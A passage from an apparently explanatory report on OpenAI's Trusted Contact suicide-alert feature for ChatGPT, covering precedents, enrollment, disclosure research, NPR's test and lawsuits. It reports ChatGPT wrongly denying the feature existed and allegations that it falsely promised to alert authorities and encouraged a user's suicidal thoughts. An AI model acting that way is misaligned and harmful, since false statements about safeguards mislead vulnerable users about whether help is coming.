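| Trusted Contact | One chosen adult | Only when reviewers approve an alert | A link to written advice |

Trusted Contact's one advantage over the interventions in these trials is speed. A clinician who calls weekly may not reach someone until days after a crisis, while OpenAI aims to review a flagged conversation within an hour. None of the trials tested whether a single fast message can make up for the lack of training and follow-up.

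### Samaritans Radar and Facebook

Before OpenAI, the British crisis-line charity Samaritans also scanned what people wrote and alerted someone else. On 29 October 2014 it launched an app called Samaritans Radar. A subscriber connected the app to their Twitter account, and it searched the posts of everyone they followed for phrases such as "hate myself" or "need someone to talk to." If it found one, it emailed the subscriber a link to the post and advice on how to respond.

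The app scanned people's posts without their consent and without telling them, and they had no say in who subscribed. A worried friend could use it, but so could a stalker who wanted to know when someone was most vulnerable. Samaritans pointed out that the posts were public. Critics, including people who talked about their own mental health on Twitter, replied that posting publicly is different from having software pick out your worst moments and email them to someone.

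Samaritans let people opt out of its Radar app, but only people who had heard of the app could do so. Samaritans suspended Radar on 7 November 2014, nine days after the launch, and closed it permanently the following March. The app didn't run long enough to show whether its emails helped anyone.

Trusted Contact avoids the main objection to Radar because both the user and the contact must agree to it. With Radar, only the person receiving the emails had to sign up.

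In 2017, Facebook began using software to find posts about suicide, and that November it expanded the system to most countries, but not to the European Union. The software scanned posts, live videos and comments from worried friends, such as "Are you ok?" Reviewers at the company then decided whether to show the person sources of help or, in urgent cases, to ask local emergency services to visit. Users didn't choose a contact and could not opt out.

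Facebook reported that the system had led to more than 100 visits by emergency services in about a month. In November 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company had helped emergency services reach around 3,500 people worldwide over the previous year.

Those numbers measure how active the system was, not whether it saved lives. Facebook didn't say how many of the people were in real danger, how many would have got help anyway, or how many were frightened or harmed by police who came to their door. Outsiders would have the same problem if OpenAI reported only the number of alerts it had sent.

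OpenAI could run a better test by inviting a randomly chosen half of users to enroll and comparing the two groups later, rather than randomly withholding alerts about enrolled users, which would be unethical. Suicide attempts are rare and OpenAI doesn't see hospital records, so the test would need a very large number of users who agreed to let researchers follow their health.

### Who would enroll

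Sophie Rottenberg's story shows why an alert could matter. She was 29 and had moved in with her parents in the fall of 2024 when her mental health got worse. Her father, a psychologist who studies depression and has had it himself, helped her find a therapist. She also had a best friend. According to NPR, none of them knew how serious her suicidal thoughts were before she died in February 2025.

Rottenberg had used a prompt from Reddit to set ChatGPT up as a therapist called Harry, and she told it about her suicidal thoughts. It advised her to see a professional, contact 988 and make a safety plan with the phone numbers of people she trusted, but it had no way of contacting those people itself. An alert to her father or her friend could have given them information they badly needed when they were already trying to help.

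But Rottenberg would have had to choose one of them first. Her mother, Laura Reiley, now thinks her daughter was deeply ashamed of falling apart after a successful career. Psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read the chat log for NPR, also saw shame in it and said ChatGPT should have explored why Rottenberg didn't want to tell her therapist. Someone who hides suicidal thoughts from her therapist, parents and best friend is unlikely to choose one of them to receive alerts that could reveal those thoughts.

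Rottenberg might have been more willing to name an emergency contact earlier, while she was well. Much of the time, she used ChatGPT for ordinary things, such as recipes, cover letters and names for a puppy. If it had asked her for a contact then, she might have entered her friend's email address without much thought. That is a guess, but it is consistent with Whiteside's focus groups, who wanted to choose someone in advance.

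Unlike Rottenberg, the members of those peer support groups had already told somebody about their suicidal thoughts. NPR reported in September 2026 that Whiteside expects the feature to help people like them, who know from experience that other people can get them through a crisis.

At the other extreme, psychologist Jennifer Lockman described people who feel that they are a burden and have often come to believe that others would be better off without them. Trusted Contact may therefore attract people who already have someone to talk to and miss many of those who don't.

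One way around this is to enroll people before they feel like a burden, as Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins recommends. Another is to avoid depending on a friend. Wilcox told NPR she would like companies to work with services such as 988, so that a trained person could join the conversation and ask what is going on. That would help users with no contact, but it would need far more staff, and some users would leave as soon as a stranger appeared.

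Wilcox called Trusted Contact "kind of a small step in the right direction." She also said an unaccepted invitation could strain a relationship and make the user feel worse. A user who already suspects that nobody wants to hear from them could take a week without an answer as confirmation.

### Whether the prospect of an alert makes people hide suicidal thoughts

Alerts depend on users continuing to write honestly. If enrolled users start leaving out their suicidal thoughts, OpenAI's software will have less to detect, and ChatGPT will have fewer chances to suggest help.

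Research on therapy gives some reason to worry that people may hide suicidal thoughts because they fear the consequences of disclosing them. In *"It is never okay to talk about suicide"* (2020), Blanchard and Farber asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist. About 70% named practical consequences outside therapy, above all being put in a hospital against their will. Nearly half said they would be more honest if that threat were smaller or they had some control over it.

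Anonymity also affects what people disclose. *Importance of Anonymity to Encourage Honest Reporting in Mental Health Screening After Combat Deployment* (Warner et al., 2011) found that US soldiers reported depression, post-traumatic stress, suicidal thoughts and interest in getting care two to four times as often on an anonymous survey as on the army's routine health screening. Soldiers whose careers could suffer have more to lose than most ChatGPT users, but many people may confide in a chatbot because, like the soldiers taking the survey, they expect nobody to act on what they say.

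Fear of disappointing someone can also lead people to hide suicidal thoughts. *Safety Planning*, an article about patients leaving psychiatric hospitals, discusses "no-suicide contracts," in which patients promise a clinician not to harm themselves. No evidence shows that the contracts work, and patients may hide suicidal thoughts to avoid admitting they broke the promise. Trusted Contact asks for no such promise, but a user whose mother cried after the last alert may hide suicidal thoughts from ChatGPT to spare her another one.

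An experiment with teenagers suggests the opposite. *Effectiveness of emergency department-based and initiated youth suicide prevention interventions* (2023) describes a 2012 trial in which researchers told some teenagers, before they filled in a suicide-risk questionnaire, that a staff member would follow up in person. There was no clear difference between the groups in the suicidal thoughts they reported, although the researchers had expected the teenagers who were told about the follow-up to report less risk. However, the follow-up was a 20-minute session with a trained stranger, which a teenager may mind much less than a message to someone they live with.

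These findings suggest that what people hide depends on what they expect to happen if they disclose it. A check-in from a chosen friend is much less frightening than forced hospitalization, and being able to remove the contact gives the user some of the control that Blanchard and Farber's participants wanted. But a worried contact may still call emergency services, so a user who has been hospitalized against their will may see the alert as the first step toward being hospitalized again.

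The effect may also change over time. A user might enroll, forget about it, and write freely until the first warning appears months later. After that, they know which kind of message triggers a warning. They could phone their contact, as OpenAI hopes, or choose milder words. They could also open a second ChatGPT account with no contact, as Wilcox pointed out, or switch to another company's chatbot.

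Saying less to ChatGPT might help some people. Reiley believes that if her daughter hadn't had the chatbot, more of her distress would have shown in her relationships with her friend, her therapist or her parents. If she is right, a user who finds ChatGPT a little less private might talk to a person instead. But the user might also tell no one, and the research doesn't show which is more likely.

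OpenAI could look for the effect in its own data by checking whether enrolled users mention suicide less often after a warning. A drop wouldn't prove the effect, since crises often pass on their own and some users will have got help. OpenAI could also ask users in an anonymous survey whether they have held anything back because of their contact.

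## What testing and disclosure have shown since launch

The possibility of an alert can change what people tell ChatGPT only if they know Trusted Contact exists. In September 2026, four months after the rollout began, NPR found that people could sign up for ChatGPT or use it without hearing about the feature.

### NPR's test

The reporter, Rhitu Chatterjee, used ChatGPT but had never seen a notice about Trusted Contact. Neither had her editor or several other users they checked with. To find out whether ChatGPT tells new users about the feature, she turned to Megan Lim, a producer at NPR's *All Things Considered* who had never used the chatbot.

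Lim set up a ChatGPT account on her phone and picked a voice, but saw no mention of Trusted Contact. When she asked the chatbot whether it had a Trusted Contact feature for people with mental health issues, it answered that it wasn't seeing one for that scenario and suggested that she was thinking of another app.

Chatterjee replied that the feature was ChatGPT's own. The chatbot then agreed that the feature existed and said it was for "serious safety concerns, not for general stress." She asked what would happen if a user didn't know about it. ChatGPT answered that nothing would happen, because users have to turn it on in settings first, and without a contact it can't notify anyone. It added that it could still respond supportively, including by suggesting that the user contact a loved one or 988.

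The corrected answers match OpenAI's help page, but the ones NPR quotes don't mention that the contact has to accept an invitation. A user who relied on the quoted answers might fill in the form and assume that alerts were already active.

This was a handful of people, most of them probably journalists and only one a new user, so their experience can't show what share of ChatGPT's users have heard of the feature. If there were eight of them and OpenAI had shown a notice to 30% of users, the chance that none of the eight had seen it would be only about 6%. But that calculation treats them as a random sample, which they weren't. Some may also have forgotten a notice or used workplace accounts that don't offer the feature.

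The chatbot's wrong answer is more worrying than the missing notice. Lim's colleague knew enough to correct it, but someone who had only vaguely heard about the feature from a friend would probably have believed the denial and stopped looking.

In August 2026, OpenAI's help page told users to ask ChatGPT to check their contact's status or explain how to manage the contact in settings. NPR's team asked whether the feature existed, not about a particular contact's status, so their test doesn't show whether ChatGPT can check that status. Enrolled users who want to be certain can look in settings, since a wrong answer from ChatGPT could leave them relying on an expired invitation.

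### No support in voice conversations

OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that Trusted Contact wasn't available in ChatGPT's voice mode but that the company was working on it. Lim seems to have been using voice mode, which may explain part of the first answer but not why ChatGPT pointed her to another app.

Raila's statement probably means that spoken conversations don't trigger alerts at all, though it could mean only that people can't set up the feature by voice. On the first reading, a man who named his sister as his trusted contact could tell ChatGPT aloud about a suicidal crisis, and she would not be alerted.

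A user might not know about the gap in voice support. The August help page lists people under 18 and shared workspaces as exclusions, but it doesn't mention voice. OpenAI could fix that by adding one sentence while it works on the feature. It does not appear to have announced voice support since September.

### "Good adoption," without figures

Raila told NPR that OpenAI had seen "good adoption" of Trusted Contact but gave no numbers. The phrase could refer to people who opened the settings page, sent an invitation or had a contact accept, though only the last group is enrolled.

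A large enrollment total could still leave most people in danger without a contact. If 1% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users had enrolled, 9 million people would have a contact. But if people showing signs of suicidal planning enrolled at the same rate as everyone else, only about 13,500 of the estimated 1.35 million each week would have one, leaving more than 1.3 million without. The real share could be higher or lower, and some of those users are teenagers who can't enroll.

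Outsiders would need to know how many invitations people send and accept, and how many contacts later leave, to judge adoption. A low acceptance rate would suggest that users choose their contacts badly or that invitations end up in spam. If most invitations were accepted but few were sent, that would suggest people don't know about the feature or don't want it.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the number of alerts either. NPR examined how people learn about Trusted Contact, but not whether alerts arrive. The closest independent evidence on delivery is still Common Sense Media's test of parent alerts, which may involve different staff and thresholds than Trusted Contact alerts.

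Researchers could run a similar test with pairs of consenting adults, one typing a scripted conversation and the other waiting for the alert. The pairs would need to enroll weeks ahead, in case account history matters as it seemed to for teenagers. The researchers could record whether the user warning appeared, whether the alert followed and how long it took. Even if they ran 30 scripted crises and every one produced an alert, the true failure rate could be as high as about 10%.

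Such a test would also put fake crises in front of reviewers who may have real ones waiting. Arranging the test with OpenAI would be safer, as long as the reviewers didn't know which conversations were scripted.

### When to suggest a contact

ChatGPT "may" suggest Trusted Contact to someone typing about suicidal thoughts, which is OpenAI's one way of telling people about the feature when it seems relevant. Raila didn't say how often ChatGPT does this.

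The invitation rules support Holly Wilcox's view that OpenAI should offer the feature before any emergency. Someone who responds to a prompt during a crisis may wait up to a week for the contact to accept, while a user who enrolled months earlier waits only for the review.

The form also asks for the contact details of someone the user could call right away. A woman who can type her brother's email address at 11 p.m. can probably text him too, and he may see her text before he sees an invitation from a company. In a crisis, ChatGPT should therefore suggest contacting that person directly first and leave enrollment for later. OpenAI already trains ChatGPT to encourage people to reach out to loved ones, but NPR doesn't report whether that suggestion comes before the one about Trusted Contact.

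A prompt during a crisis can still be useful, because it may come well before the next crisis. It also reaches people who ignored the feature when they felt fine. But Ursula Whiteside noted that someone who is very upset may find the set-up harder to follow.

If ChatGPT offered the feature to everyone, new users would have no reason to think they had been singled out as suicidal. NPR compared this with naming an emergency contact at a doctor's office, which patients do whatever the reason for their visit.

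Most people would probably skip the screen, and others would enter a name without thinking about what the role involves. Someone who names her boyfriend at 22 may have forgotten about it by 25, after they have broken up, and he would still get the alert. OpenAI could reduce both problems by offering the feature after a few weeks of use and reminding enrolled users once a year to check their choice. The reminder would take little effort and could help even people who enrolled for good reasons.

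### Lawsuits filed after the launch

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, 25 days after the rollout began. It was the first state to sue the company, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a summary of a Platformer report. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) makes ten legal claims, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and defective design. The state alleges OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe while knowing it could encourage suicide and violence. It wants damages, court orders against the practices it describes, and penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation.

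Florida doesn't mention Trusted Contact in its complaint, but it criticizes the parent alerts. It objects that OpenAI doesn't require teenagers to link their accounts to a parent's and that, even with linked accounts, parents hear about worrying content only in "limited situations." Trusted Contact is also optional and limited, but that is easier to defend for adults, who can normally decide for themselves whether a relative hears about their mental health.

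The state also repeats an allegation about Joshua Enneking, whose family was among those that sued in November 2025. ChatGPT allegedly told him it would report his suicidal thoughts to the authorities if he described specific, imminent plans, but then did not report them. If that is true, ChatGPT promised to do something that OpenAI wrote in August 2025 it was not doing. In NPR's test, ChatGPT made the opposite mistake by denying a safeguard that did exist, and either error could mislead someone about whether help is coming.

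Ten days after Florida sued, Kristie Carrier filed a private suit over the death of her daughter Alice, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal who died by suicide in July 2025. In Tech Justice Law's *Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), she alleges that GPT-4o encouraged her daughter's suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI never notified the family, who "had no idea how badly she was suffering." She wants damages and a court order requiring reasonable safeguards for other users.

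Carrier also says that Alice asked ChatGPT how to deal with suicidal thoughts in March 2024, and that it responded appropriately, advising her to reach out to someone she trusted and make a safety plan. If Trusted Contact had existed then, a suggestion to enroll would have come about 16 months before Alice's death, leaving plenty of time for someone to accept. A suggestion in her last days might have come too late, though nobody can know whether she would have named anyone at either point.

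On 12 June, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reported that the subpoena demands records on subjects including advertising, user engagement and the handling of health data. A subpoena is part of an investigation, so it doesn't accuse OpenAI of breaking the law. The states could obtain unpublished internal figures from OpenAI, though they might not make them public.

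Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed in separate state courts but share lawyers, and their complaints contain large passages of identical text, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

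OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. Its examples, in the statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, were parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate model protections. The company didn't mention Trusted Contact, which makes sense in a reply about teenagers.

The number of private lawsuits has also grown. Bernard and Hendrix count four new suits that Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed in San Francisco on 14 October, after a dozen earlier ones in California. Many of the earlier cases are part of the coordinated California proceeding, and Tech Justice Law expects the new ones to join it. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). Trusted Contact would not have been available to someone that young.

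The allegations in all these complaints are unproven, and they mostly concern how ChatGPT talks to people and how OpenAI advertises it. A ruling on those questions wouldn't show whether alerts to contacts work. Plaintiffs could still cite Trusted Contact to argue that OpenAI could have built an alert for adults sooner, while OpenAI could cite it as evidence that it keeps improving its safeguards. Courts often limit the use of later safety improvements to prove earlier fault, so the feature may matter more in negotiations and public argument than at trial.

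### Similar laws and features elsewhere

California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. As passed, neither law requires the company to alert a person the user has chosen. California's law, Senate Bill 243, also requires companies to report to the state each year, from July 2027, how many crisis referrals they have made, but not how many alerts they have sent to contacts. It is uncertain whether any rival chatbot now offers adults a similar alert. Trusted Contact covers only ChatGPT, so if an enrolled user switches to another chatbot, their contact may not hear about a crisis there.
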